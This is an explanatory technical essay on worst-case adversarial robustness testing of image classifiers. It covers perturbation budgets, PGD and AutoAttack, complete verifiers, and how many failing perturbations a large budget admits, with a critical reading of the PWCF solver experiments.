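# Worst-case adversarial evaluation when the perturbation budget is too large: multiple solutions, varied attacks and the cost of exhaustive search

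## What a worst-case robustness test measures

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. Researchers have known since 2013 that very small changes to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make a classifier name the wrong thing. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. A worst-case robustness test checks, for each picture, whether any alteration up to a fixed size makes the classifier fail. A classifier can withstand a million random alterations and still fail this test, because it fails if even one permitted alteration fools it.

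Some notation helps. The input x is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, has 3,072 of them. The classifier f turns x into one score (a logit) per category and predicts the category with the highest score; the true category is y. A loss ℓ(y, f(x)) condenses the scores and the true category into one number, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The evaluator then picks a distance d and a limit ε, the perturbation budget, and these two choices fix the perturbation set:

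$$\Delta(x) = \{x' \in [0,1]^n : d(x,x') \le \varepsilon\}$$

A failing perturbation is an allowed change that turns an input x into a point x′ that the classifier gets wrong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defined exactly what an attacker may do by the set of allowed changes, so that a guarantee could cover every attack within that set, not just known ones.

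### Four distances

Most work uses one of four distances. Take a four-number input and the change v = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0):

| Distance | What it measures | Size of v |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many numbers change at all | 2 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | ordinary straight-line length | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 0.4 |

The change (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) has the same ℓ∞ size as v but more than twice its ℓ1 size, so the choice of distance decides which changes count as equally large. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lists the customary budgets for CIFAR-10 as 0.03 in ℓ∞ (roughly 8 steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale), 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. An ℓ1 budget of 12 is enough to move all 3,072 numbers in an image by about one brightness step each, or to move twelve of them all the way from 0 to 1.

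### Two optimisation problems

An evaluator can fix the budget and look for the most damaging change inside it. This is loss-maximising search, which Liang and colleagues call the max-loss form:

$$\max_{x'} \ \ell(y, f(x')) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,x') \le \varepsilon,\ \ x' \in [0,1]^n$$

Or the evaluator can leave the budget open and look for the smallest change that produces a wrong prediction (smallest-change search, or the min-radius form):

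$$\min_{x'} \ d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{i \neq y} f_i(x') \ge f_y(x'),\ \ x' \in [0,1]^n$$

Loss-maximising search returns an altered picture, and the evaluator checks whether the classifier mislabels it. Repeating this over a test set gives robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which the search found no failing perturbation. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 pictures correctly and the search finds failing perturbations for 30 of those 95, measured robust accuracy is 65%.

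Smallest-change search returns a length for each picture, called its robustness radius. Exact radii would give the true robust accuracy at any budget ε, which is the share of pictures that are classified correctly and have a radius above ε. The radii can't be recovered from robust accuracy at one budget, because testing at that budget only shows whether each picture's radius is above or below ε.

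### Projected gradient descent

The standard method for the max-loss form is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It climbs the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer that stuck.) With the ℓ∞ distance one step reads

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\Delta(x)}\big(x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(y, f(x_t)))\big)$$

The gradient shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. PGD moves every value by the step size α in the direction that does. The projection Π then moves any value that has left the perturbation set back to the nearest permitted one. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained their models with ten steps of 2/255 under a budget of 8/255. With that budget, a colour value of 100 on the 0–255 scale can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the search starts at 100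 and the gradient stays positive, the value reaches 108 in four steps and the projection undoes the other six. PGD needs a fast way to project, which exists for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but not for most other distances.

The loss of a neural network has many peaks within the perturbation set, and PGD climbs whichever is near its starting point. Evaluators therefore run it several times from random starts and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues used 100,000 starts for each of a handful of images, and the runs ended at points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. The researchers took this as evidence that no gradient-based method would do much better, though they granted that an isolated higher peak could exist.

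That reading was somewhat optimistic, in part because of the loss. Writing z for the scores, the usual choice is cross-entropy,

$$\mathrm{CE} = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and the main alternative is the margin loss,

$$\mathrm{ML} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

which is positive exactly when some wrong category outscores the right one. Suppose the scores are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.1 and the first category is correct. Cross-entropy is then about 0.56 and the margin loss is −0.5. Now multiply all the scores by 100. Every prediction of this classifier stays the same, so its robustness does too, but cross-entropy drops to around 10⁻²² and its gradient all but disappears. PGD has nothing left to follow.

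In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly all entries of its gradient were zero, and the defence appeared robust to PGD. After they divided the scores by a constant, the same attack measured the model's robustness much more accurately. The margin loss is less sensitive to scaling, though extreme scaling can affect it too. They propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the DLR is −0.26 both before and after the multiplication.

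### What AutoAttack combines

Croce and Hein also blamed PGD's fixed step size. Their Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget, checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising, and when progress stalls it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. AutoAttack, the package that came out of this work, runs four attacks on each picture:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy;
- Auto-PGD on a version of the DLR loss that aims at one chosen wrong category at a time, over nine such categories;
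- FAB (fast adaptive boundary), a smallest-change search that repeatedly replaces the classifier's decision boundary with a flat approximation and projects onto it;
- Square Attack, a random search of up to 5,000 queries that uses no gradients at all.

A picture counts as robust only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the package on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and runs the same four attacks.

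### Ceilings and proofs

Finding a failing perturbation proves that the classifier fails on that picture, but an unsuccessful search proves very little, because it may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and another attack can lower it but never raise it. The radius found by a smallest-change search is also an upper bound, because a smaller failing change may exist. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust models, gives each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and also its best known accuracy, so that results from a stronger attack can correct the first number.

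Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds a failing perturbation or proves that none exists. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this for ReLU networks, which consist of linear maps and the function max(0, z). Each max(0, z) either outputs zero or passes its input through, so an on–off variable can describe it exactly. The network becomes a set of linear constraints with some on–off variables, and the verifier maximises the margin loss subject to them. If the maximum is negative, no failing perturbation exists. The solver splits the problem into cases and discards every case whose largest possible margin loss is negative. The problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially.

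The share of pictures proven robust is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound. Repeated queries can bound a single picture's robustness radius in the same way. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a procedure in which a proof at some ε raises the lower bound on the radius and a perturbation that causes an error reduces the upper bound.

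Verifiers have bugs, like other software. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) reports a test on networks with exactly known radii, with the budget set just above the radius so that a failure had to exist. On some of these networks, a popular verifier wrongly reported that there was no failure, and its developers have since fixed the bug. Rounding causes a subtler problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, point out that many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while networks run in finite precision, so the result for a case very close to the boundary can depend on how the computer does the arithmetic.

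### Three meanings of "too large"

People call a perturbation budget too large for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ as well.

From here on, a budget ε that is "too large" mainly means one larger than a picture's robustness radius. The perturbation set then generally contains many failing perturbations, and an attack returns one of them. Liang and colleagues say that evaluators commonly set budgets substantially above the radius of many samples. Their own estimates support this more in some distances than in others. On 88 CIFAR-10 pictures, for one model trained to resist attacks, they estimated a median ℓ1 radius of 7.29, far below the usual budget of 12. The median ℓ∞ radius was 0.025, slightly below the budget of 0.03, and the median ℓ2 radius was 0.88, well above the usual 0.5. These estimates are upper bounds, so the true radii may be smaller, but a budget can evidently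 be too large in one distance and modest in another on the same pictures.

A budget can also be large enough to change what the picture shows. In ℓ∞, every perturbation set at ε = 0.5 contains the same uniform grey square, but the problem starts well below that budget. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define for each input the size of the smallest change that puts it in a different category according to human judgement. They looked for such changes in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, on which one model had a proof of 87% robust accuracy at ε = 0.4. When they altered digits by hand within that budget, people saw a different digit in 88% of cases, and the model's predictions matched the human labels only 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed that the model would still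 classify a 3 as a 3 after the alteration had turned it into a 5.

Even at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, an attack can change a picture enough that its original label no longer fits. From a small human study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this happened to about 10% of the pictures AutoAttack produced against their best model, so scoring against the original labels counts some defensible answers as failures. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people spotted altered pictures more than 80% of the time at 8/255, but a visibly altered picture usually still fits its original label.

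In the remaining sense, a budget is too large when a complete verifier cannot search the whole perturbation set before its time limit. For ℓ0 budgets, a 28-by-28 image has about 80 million sets of three pixels and about 2.4 trillion sets of five. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for ℓ0 perturbations, verified 99.8% of candidate cases at a budget of three pixels, 98.8% at four and 86.6% at five, with a limit of half an hour for most networks. The rate fell even though two of the most demanding networks were tested only at three pixels. For ℓ∞, the workable budget depends heavily on the network. VNN-COMP 2026 included small vision transformers (a more complicated design than plain ReLU networks) with two or three layers, at a budget of 1/255 and with 100 seconds per image.

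A larger budget does not always mean more work, however. Bosman and colleagues tested three small MNIST networks over a range of ε, and 474 of their queries hit a one-hour limit, many of them near the radius, where failures first appear. Their general-purpose solver also struggled on many queries where a failure probably existed. They attributed this to its lack of a built-in attack, which modern verifiers often use to look for a failure quickly. For a verifier with such an attack, a query well above the radius is often easy, because the program can stop as soon as it finds one failing perturbation.

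## Why a large budget admits many failing perturbations

Take a picture whose smallest failing change, measured in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞, has size r, and a budget ε larger than r. Just past the nearest failing point there are normally points where a wrong category strictly outscores the right one. The scores vary continuously with the input, so everything close enough to such a point fails too. The perturbation set therefore contains a solid chunk of failing inputs, and a solid chunk holds infinitely many points. (For real image files the number is finite but no more manageable. At a budget of 8/255 each colour value has up to 17 permitted levels, so a CIFAR-10 picture has up to 17³⁰⁷² altered versions, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰.)

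Liang and colleagues use this geometry to explain why different attacks return such different perturbations for the same image. They use the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Every failing perturbation then has the maximum loss, so the max-loss problem has infinitely many solutions. In their diagram, an ℓ1 ball around the input crosses the decision boundary in two places, and the failing perturbations in one place are denser, or spread more evenly over the coordinates, than those in the other. They measure sparsity by the ratio of a perturbation's ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm. This ratio is 1 when a single number changes and √n (about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image) when all n numbers change equally.

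### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, u and v. It starts at (0, 0) and can move in any direction (ignore the limits of 0 and 1). The prediction flips when 2u + v ≥ 2. The nearest failing point depends on the distance:

| Distance | Nearest failing point | Robustness radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| ℓ2 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.894 |
| ℓ∞ | (2/3, 2/3) | 0.667 |

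In the ℓ1 norm, the smallest change alters only u, because each unit of change in u has twice the effect of a unit in v. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the larger of the two changes, so v can change by as much as u without increasing the norm.

With an ℓ1 budget of 2, twice the radius, the perturbation set is a diamond of area 8 with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The line 2u + v = 2 cuts off a triangle with corners at (0, 2), (2, 0) and (4/3, −2/3). Its area is 4/3, so one sixth of the diamond fails. The triangle contains (2, 0), which changes one number and has a sparsity ratio of 1, and (1, 1), which changes both numbers equally and has a ratio of 1.41, the highest possible for two numbers.

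A search for the smallest change that makes the model fail can also have ties. If the prediction flipped at u + v ≥ 1 instead, every point on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) would be a nearest failing point in ℓ1. All of these points would have size 1, so Liang and colleagues consider the robustness radius insensitive to multiple solutions. This is true of the exact radius, but a search that stops at a failing point further out gives a radius that is too large.

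### How the loss changes the number of solutions

With a budget of 2, the 0/1 loss has the same value over the whole triangle of failing perturbations. The margin loss in this example is 2u + v − 2, which has a single maximum at (2, 0). There are therefore infinitely many solutions under the 0/1 loss and only one under the margin loss, even though the classifier, the budget and the triangle are the same.

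Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the set of solutions may change with the loss. Their own solver reintroduces ties by capping the margin loss at 0.01. Any positive value already means that the attack has succeeded, and without the cap the loss can grow until it outweighs the budget constraint. In the example, the capped loss is constant over 99% of the triangle, so the solver can stop anywhere in that region.

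To measure robust accuracy, an evaluator needs to find only one maximum of the margin loss. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) prove this for any classifier in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. If the largest margin loss in the perturbation set is positive, the perturbation that attains it is a failure, and if it is zero or negative, no failing perturbation exists. Their attack based on this result searches separately for each wrong category and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin loss. It matched AutoAttack on leading robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. However, the proof assumes that the search finds the global maximum, and a gradient search may stop at a lower local maximum.

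Cross-entropy has no such guarantee, even at its true maximum. Robey and colleagues give an example, illustrated here with specific numbers. Suppose there are ten categories and a search can reach two points. At the first, the classifier gives the right category a probability of 0.11, one wrong category 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. At the second, the right category has 0.49 and a wrong one has 0.51, so the classifier fails, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. A search that maximises cross-entropy ends at the first point and misses the failure.

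With ten categories, a cross-entropy above ln 10 (about 2.30) always means a wrong prediction, and one below ln 2 (about 0.69) always means a right one. Between those values, the prediction can be right or wrong, so a search guided by the loss can end at a correctly classified point even when the budget contains many failures.

### Does a larger failing set make the test less reliable?

In the shorter workshop paper *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues conclude that a faithful robust accuracy may be unattainable "in principle", because different attacks favour different patterns and there may be infinitely many patterns. At the same point in the longer paper, they make the weaker claim that it may be unattainable "in practice".

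Only the second wording is defensible. True robust accuracy depends only on whether each picture has a failing perturbation, not on how many it has. For a small network, a complete verifier can determine this without listing any perturbations.

The argument has a gap even as a claim about practice. Robust accuracy counts a picture as an error if even one allowed perturbation makes the model fail, and enlarging the budget never removes a failing perturbation. In the two-number example, one crude attack changes only u, another changes u and v equally, and a third changes only v.

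| ℓ1 budget | Share of the ball that fails | Only u | Both equally | Only v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.6% | succeeds | misses | misses |
| 1.5 | 7.4% | succeeds | succeeds | misses |
| 2 | 16.7% | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| 4 | 33.3% | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

At a budget of 1.1, only an attack that favours the right pattern finds a failure, while at 2 any of the attacks finds one. So the pattern matters most when the budget is barely above the radius. The abundance of solutions that worries Liang and colleagues makes this particular test easier. In one of their experiments, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ1 budget of 12, a single attack reduced robust accuracy to zero.

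The shares in the table shouldn't be applied to real pictures. If the boundary stays flat but the input has 3,072 numbers and the ℓ2 budget is twice the radius, fewer than one in 10¹⁹⁰ points of the ball fail. Random guessing will almost never find one, but a single full-length step along the gradient still does. In high dimensions, a failure is easy to find when the gradient leads to it, which doesn't always happen in neural networks. The best reply on behalf of Liang and colleagues starts from the fact that attacks do miss failures on some pictures, and that different attacks miss them on different pictures.

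### What repeated searches find

Mądry and colleagues ran their restart experiment on five MNIST digits and five CIFAR-10 pictures. The runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss. The losses clustered on both ordinary networks and networks trained to resist attacks.

The ℓ2 distances between the end points were close to those between random points of the ℓ∞ ball. At a CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, that distance is about 1.4, nearly three times the customary ℓ2 budget. The angles were close to 90°, as they are for unrelated directions in a space of this size. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss was lower in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The peaks were therefore separate, unlike the single connected triangle of the two-number example. Mądry and colleagues also found that the perturbations lost their alignment with the gradient at the original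 picture as they grew larger.

A more recent experiment gives weaker support for the same conclusion. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that grows a perturbation at random and then refines it by binary search. Different random seeds gave different successful perturbations, and the paper concludes that the problem has many local optima. Different end points alone can't establish that, because a search could also stop at different places in the triangle. The perturbations also differed in size and loss, which is stronger evidence, although a random search that stops early could produce some of those differences.

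Nearly equal losses don't guarantee equal outcomes, since the boundary between correct and incorrect classification can fall within the cluster. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST tests, their robust network had 91.8% accuracy against 100 steps of PGD from one start, and 89.3% against 20 starts. The single run had therefore missed a failure on roughly 250 of the 10,000 test digits.

Others found the same on CIFAR-10. In *ME-Net* (2019), a test of the Mądry defence gave accuracies of 43.8%, 43.3% and 41.9% with 10, 20 and 50 restarts, so accuracy was still falling when the test ended. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) separates the effect of longer runs from that of more restarts. Running the attack for 100 steps without restarts only lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 57.2%. With 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, accuracy was 52.9%. This last figure comes from a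 subset of 1,000 images, which could shift it by up to three points either way, but the gap is 4.3 points.

An experiment with nested perturbation sets gives cleaner proof that searches miss failing perturbations. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and capped how far any single colour value could move. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so a perfect search could not do better with the cap. Yet Auto-PGD's success rate against a vision transformer on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) rose from 63.5% without a cap to 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. The uncapped search must have missed failures on at least 3.75% of the pictures.

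Liang and colleagues likewise found that pooling attacks exposed failures that each single attack had missed. So they are right to recommend varied attacks, but because some pictures have failures that most searches don't reach, not because of the number of solutions, as they argue. The two-number example suggests that many of these pictures have a radius only slightly smaller than the budget, though the restart results can't confirm this.

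Such misses don't always change a study's conclusion. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares standard transformer networks with a variant that has a different attention mechanism. Three random starts per image raised the attack's success rate on all four image collections, and the variant remained at least as vulnerable as the standard design.

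### Purposes that need coverage

To measure robust accuracy, a search has to find at most one failing perturbation per image. Other uses of the same search require finding every failing perturbation, or at least every kind, so a large failing set is a problem for them.

Adversarial training is one of them. In this method, developers repeatedly search for damaging perturbations and adjust the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss on them. The aim is to lower the worst-case loss φ(θ), the maximum over allowed perturbations δ of the loss g(θ, δ). A classical result, Danskin's theorem, gives the rate at which φ changes when the parameters move in a direction h:

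$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \sup_{\delta \in \delta^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta g(\theta, \delta)$$

Here δ*(θ) is the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. When there are several, a step against the gradient at one of them may not lower the worst-case loss, although Mądry and colleagues deduced from the theorem that it does. Their proof shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, which doesn't imply that it falls in the opposite direction.

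Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and their gradients with respect to two parameters are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). A small step against the first gradient, scaled by t, changes the parameters by (−2t, −t). The loss on the first perturbation falls by 5t, but the loss on the second rises by 3t, so the worst case gets worse. A developer who knows both perturbations can average the gradients to (0, 1) and step against that, which lowers both losses by t. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) recounts this objection to following a single perturbation's gradient, which Latorre and colleagues raised, and describes a similar remedy that collects a finite number of adversarial examples and looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) has a formulation that replaces the single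 worst perturbation with a probability distribution over many.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Exact ties may be rare under cross-entropy, but the tight clusters of final losses suggest that near-ties are common, and a training step of ordinary size can make a nearly tied perturbation the new worst case. On the other hand, Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. They drew a new random start each time they reused an image, so the network was trained on a variety of failures over time even though each search returned only one.

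Patching is even harder, because blocking one failure may leave similar ones possible. In the two-number example, suppose the attack returns (2, 0) and the developer then limits each number to a change of 0.9. Clipping the old attack gives (0.9, 0), which is harmless, so the patch seems to work. But a new search under the same limit finds (0.9, 0.9), which fails with an ℓ1 size of 1.8, smaller than the original attack's 2.

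Shirian and colleagues measured the same effect on real classifiers. Across 18 combinations of attack, standard model and image collection, attacks that searched again under a cap of 32/255 or less kept a median of 97% of their original success. Clipping finished perturbations instead gave success rates up to 88 percentage points lower than a new search. Networks trained to resist attacks varied more in their response to the cap. A more successful attacker does not necessarily find more kinds of failure to patch. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), attacks on a language model grew more successful as they became less varied.

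Coverage also matters when comparing how often models fail. A second classifier for the two-number input might flip its prediction only when u ≥ 1.9. With an ℓ1 budget of 2, it would fail at one in 800 points within the budget, compared with one in six for the first classifier. A robust-accuracy test would count both as failures, but random disturbances within that budget would make the first fail far more often.

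The failing perturbations for one picture may also lead to several wrong categories, some of them more serious mistakes than others. An attack that makes a classifier label a lorry as a car tells us little about whether it can mistake the lorry for a bird. A separate search for each wrong category answers that question, but it returns only one perturbation per category, so it doesn't show how many others lead to the same mistake.

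## Experiments that compare solvers, losses and norms

The distance, the loss and the solver all influence which failing perturbation a search returns. Liang and colleagues measured these effects by running their own solver alongside two from AutoAttack: Auto-PGD (APGD), which maximises the loss within a budget, and FAB, which looks for the smallest change. They concluded that a trustworthy robust accuracy needs as many solvers as possible, but their results support using a second loss more strongly than they support adding solvers.

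### How PWCF works

Their solver is PyGRANSO with constraint-folding, or PWCF. PyGRANSO is a general program for minimising a function under constraints. Liang, Mitchell and Sun (2022), in *NCVX*, introduced it as a version of an older MATLAB package, with automatic gradients and support for graphics processors. Unlike PGD, PyGRANSO doesn't project, so it isn't limited to the few distances with a fast projection. It can leave the perturbation set and come back, guided by a penalty function:

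$$\phi(x') = \mu \, g(x') + v(x')$$

Here g is the quantity to minimise (the distance, or the loss with its sign reversed), v is the total amount by which x′ breaks the constraints, and μ sets their relative weight. At each iteration the solver computes a direction by solving a simplified version of the problem. If that direction would reduce the violation too little, the solver lowers μ and computes a new one. It then runs a line search, which tries different step lengths until one reduces the penalty function enough.

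A CIFAR-10 picture brings 6,144 constraints before the budget even comes in, because each of its 3,072 numbers must be at least 0 and at most 1. So many constraints slow the solver down badly, and constraint-folding replaces them with a single one. If each constraint has the form cᵢ(x′) ≤ 0, the folded version is

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \max\{c_i(x'), 0\}^2} \ \le\ 0$$

For the four numbers (1.03, 0.5, −0.04, 0.2), the excesses are 0.03 and 0.04, so the left side is 0.05. It is zero only when every number is in range, so the folded problem allows exactly the same pictures. But the new function has kinks, which PyGRANSO can handle and many other solvers can't.

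The ℓ∞ distance causes a separate difficulty because its gradient involves only the value that has changed most, so a step may adjust only a handful of a picture's 3,072 values. PWCF instead gives each value its own limit of ±ε, and folds those limits too. In *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) ran three versions of the solver for up to ten minutes each on one CIFAR-10 picture with an ℓ∞ budget. Only the version with both separate limits and folding finished.

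PWCF begins with ten random starts, runs each for a few dozen iterations (more on larger images), and continues with the most promising. It stops when the constraint violation is below a tolerance, usually 0.01, and a combination of recent gradients is close to zero, which indicates a stationary point where no small move would improve the result much. PWCF also has an iteration cap, 400 in the loss-maximising runs, but a run that reaches the cap still provides two measurements of how far it was from finishing, which APGD and FAB do not.

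A stationary point may be a poor solution. In an appendix on adversarial training, Liang and colleagues discuss maximising max(x, 0)² for x between −1 and 1. The maximum is at x = 1, but the slope at x = 0 is zero, so a solver that started there would satisfy the stationarity condition without improving the objective. Checking the condition can therefore show that a run was still improving when it stopped, but not that it converged to a poor solution.

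PWCF could also take about ten times as long as APGD on loss-maximising problems. On smallest-change problems, it was faster than FAB on average, except for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

### AutoAttack's iteration cap

AutoAttack limits each run of APGD or FAB to 100 iterations by default. Liang and colleagues raised the limit to 500 for 88 CIFAR-10 images and to 1,000 for 85 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Many runs reached their best value well after iteration 100, and for some even the higher limit may have been too low. They conclude that the default leads to "premature termination".

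FAB's best value is the smallest radius it finds, so stopping early makes the estimated radius too large. APGD's best value is the highest loss it finds, but a higher loss doesn't change robust accuracy once the classifier has failed. The effect of stopping APGD early on robust accuracy therefore depends on when a run first finds a failure, which the histograms don't show.

An attack can succeed well before its loss stops rising. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD runs against small networks that classify pictures of clothing. On the network without adversarial training, most failures came right after the first step, although the average loss kept rising. Two adversarially trained networks had similar losses at a budget of 0.1, and their robust accuracies at that budget were also similar (73% and 75%). Durgule argues that loss curves can't separate weaker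 models from stronger ones, but the argument compares those losses with accuracies at a budget of 0.2 (8% and 68%).

Shortening an attack seems to weaken it only slightly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports an evaluation that cut AutoAttack from 100 steps to 40, left out FAB, and gave accuracies only about 0.5% higher than the published ones. This suggests that APGD finds most of the failures it will find fairly early, though it doesn't show what 500 steps would add.

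Raising the iteration cap may have caused some runs to reach their best values later. APGD fits its step-size schedule to the cap, so a run capped at 500 iterations keeps taking large steps for longer than one capped at 100. The experiment is good evidence that AutoAttack's runs often stop before they converge, but weak evidence that they stop before finding a failure.

### Sparsity by norm, loss and solver

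To compare the perturbations themselves, Liang and colleagues used 500 ImageNet-100 pictures and a classifier without adversarial training. They chose a weak classifier so that every attack would succeed and they would compare only successful perturbations. For each perturbation they computed the sparsity ratio (ℓ1 norm over ℓ2 norm), which is at most about 388 for pictures of the usual 224 by 224 pixels.

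The norm had the clearest effect. With the same solver and loss, moving from ℓ1 to ℓ2 to ℓ∞ shifted the whole histogram towards denser perturbations. The nearest failing points in the two-number example shift in the same way.

The loss also had an effect, larger for PWCF than for APGD, but its direction varied. Both versions of the study illustrate this with one picture of a fish. With an ℓ2 budget, PWCF's changes to the picture were more concentrated near zero under the margin loss than under cross-entropy. In the workshop version, Liang and colleagues also show the picture with an ℓ1 budget, where the changes were closer to zero under cross-entropy. One picture isn't enough to tell which loss gives sparser perturbations, and there may be no general answer.

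PWCF's perturbations also covered a wider range of sparsity than APGD's for the same norm and loss, and in smallest-change search a wider range than FAB's. Liang and colleagues treat this as a difference between solvers. However, their PWCF runs used either the capped margin loss or cross-entropy with a cap of its own, at the logarithm of the number of categories (about 4.6 for a hundred). As in the two-number example, a capped loss lets the solver stop anywhere in a large failing region. APGD goes on raising the loss until its iterations run out, which may drive different runs towards similar perturbations. An APGD run with the same capped losses would have shown how much of the extra spread comes from the solver. (The cap can't explain the comparison with FAB, because smallest-change search doesn't use a loss.)

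The ratio is a narrow measure of variety. A perturbation that changes 30 numbers equally has a ratio of about 5.5 whether those numbers are in the fish or in the background, and regardless of which wrong category results.

These measurements also don't fully support the use that Liang and colleagues make of them. Every attack succeeded on every picture, so the histograms can't show that a search with one pattern finds failures that a search with another pattern misses. They needed a more robust classifier to show that, but they didn't measure sparsity on the robust classifiers in their accuracy tests.

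They also use the patterns to explain why adversarial training against one norm gives little protection against others. They argue that a network learns to resist only the patterns it has seen. Their main example is training with a perceptual distance, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed as a defence that would also work against unseen attacks. Perturbations found with this distance had about the same sparsity as APGD's ℓ2 perturbations. When APGD attacked a perceptually trained model and an ℓ2-trained model with an ℓ1 budget of 1,200, both fell to 0% robust accuracy.

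The similar sparsity fits their explanation. The 0% result adds very little support, because the budget was about three times the median ℓ1 radius (391) that they estimated for a perceptually trained model. At a budget that large, both models might have failed completely even if training had made them somewhat robust to ℓ1 attacks.

### What a second loss and a second solver add

Liang and colleagues used adversarially trained models for the accuracy tests. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each search left correctly classified, so a lower figure means a stronger search. A "both" column counts only the pictures that stayed correctly classified under both losses, and the last column counts only those that did so under all four searches.

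| Test (budget) | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, margin | APGD, both | PWCF, cross-entropy | PWCF, margin | PWCF, both | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 (12) | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 17.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 (0.5) | 81.81 | 81.06 | 80.92 | 81.99 | 81.02 | 80.87 | 80.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ (0.03) | 69.44 | 67.71 | 67.33 | 88.71 | 68.20 | 68.17 | 67.26 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 (4.7) | 42.44 | 44.06 | 40.86 | 42.50 | 43.52 | 40.60 | 40.46 |
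| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ (0.016) | 46.78 | 47.54 | 45.20 | 73.92 | 47.72 | 47.72 | 45.12 |

On ImageNet-100 with the ℓ2 budget, APGD with cross-entropy leaves 42.44% of the images correctly classified, and adding the margin loss lowers this to 40.86%. PWCF with both losses reaches 40.60%, and pooling all the attacks gives 40.46%. The validation set has 5,000 images, so the last drop, from 40.60% to 40.46%, amounts to seven images.

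The other rows are similar. Across the four ℓ2 and ℓ∞ tests, pooling the solvers' results lowers the better solver's two-loss figure by only 0.07 to 0.14 points. Adding a second loss lowers APGD's better single-loss figure by 0.14 and 0.38 points in the CIFAR-10 tests, and by 1.58 points in both ImageNet-100 tests. The ℓ1 test can't be used to compare the benefit of a second solver with that of a second loss, because APGD with the margin loss already succeeds on every image.

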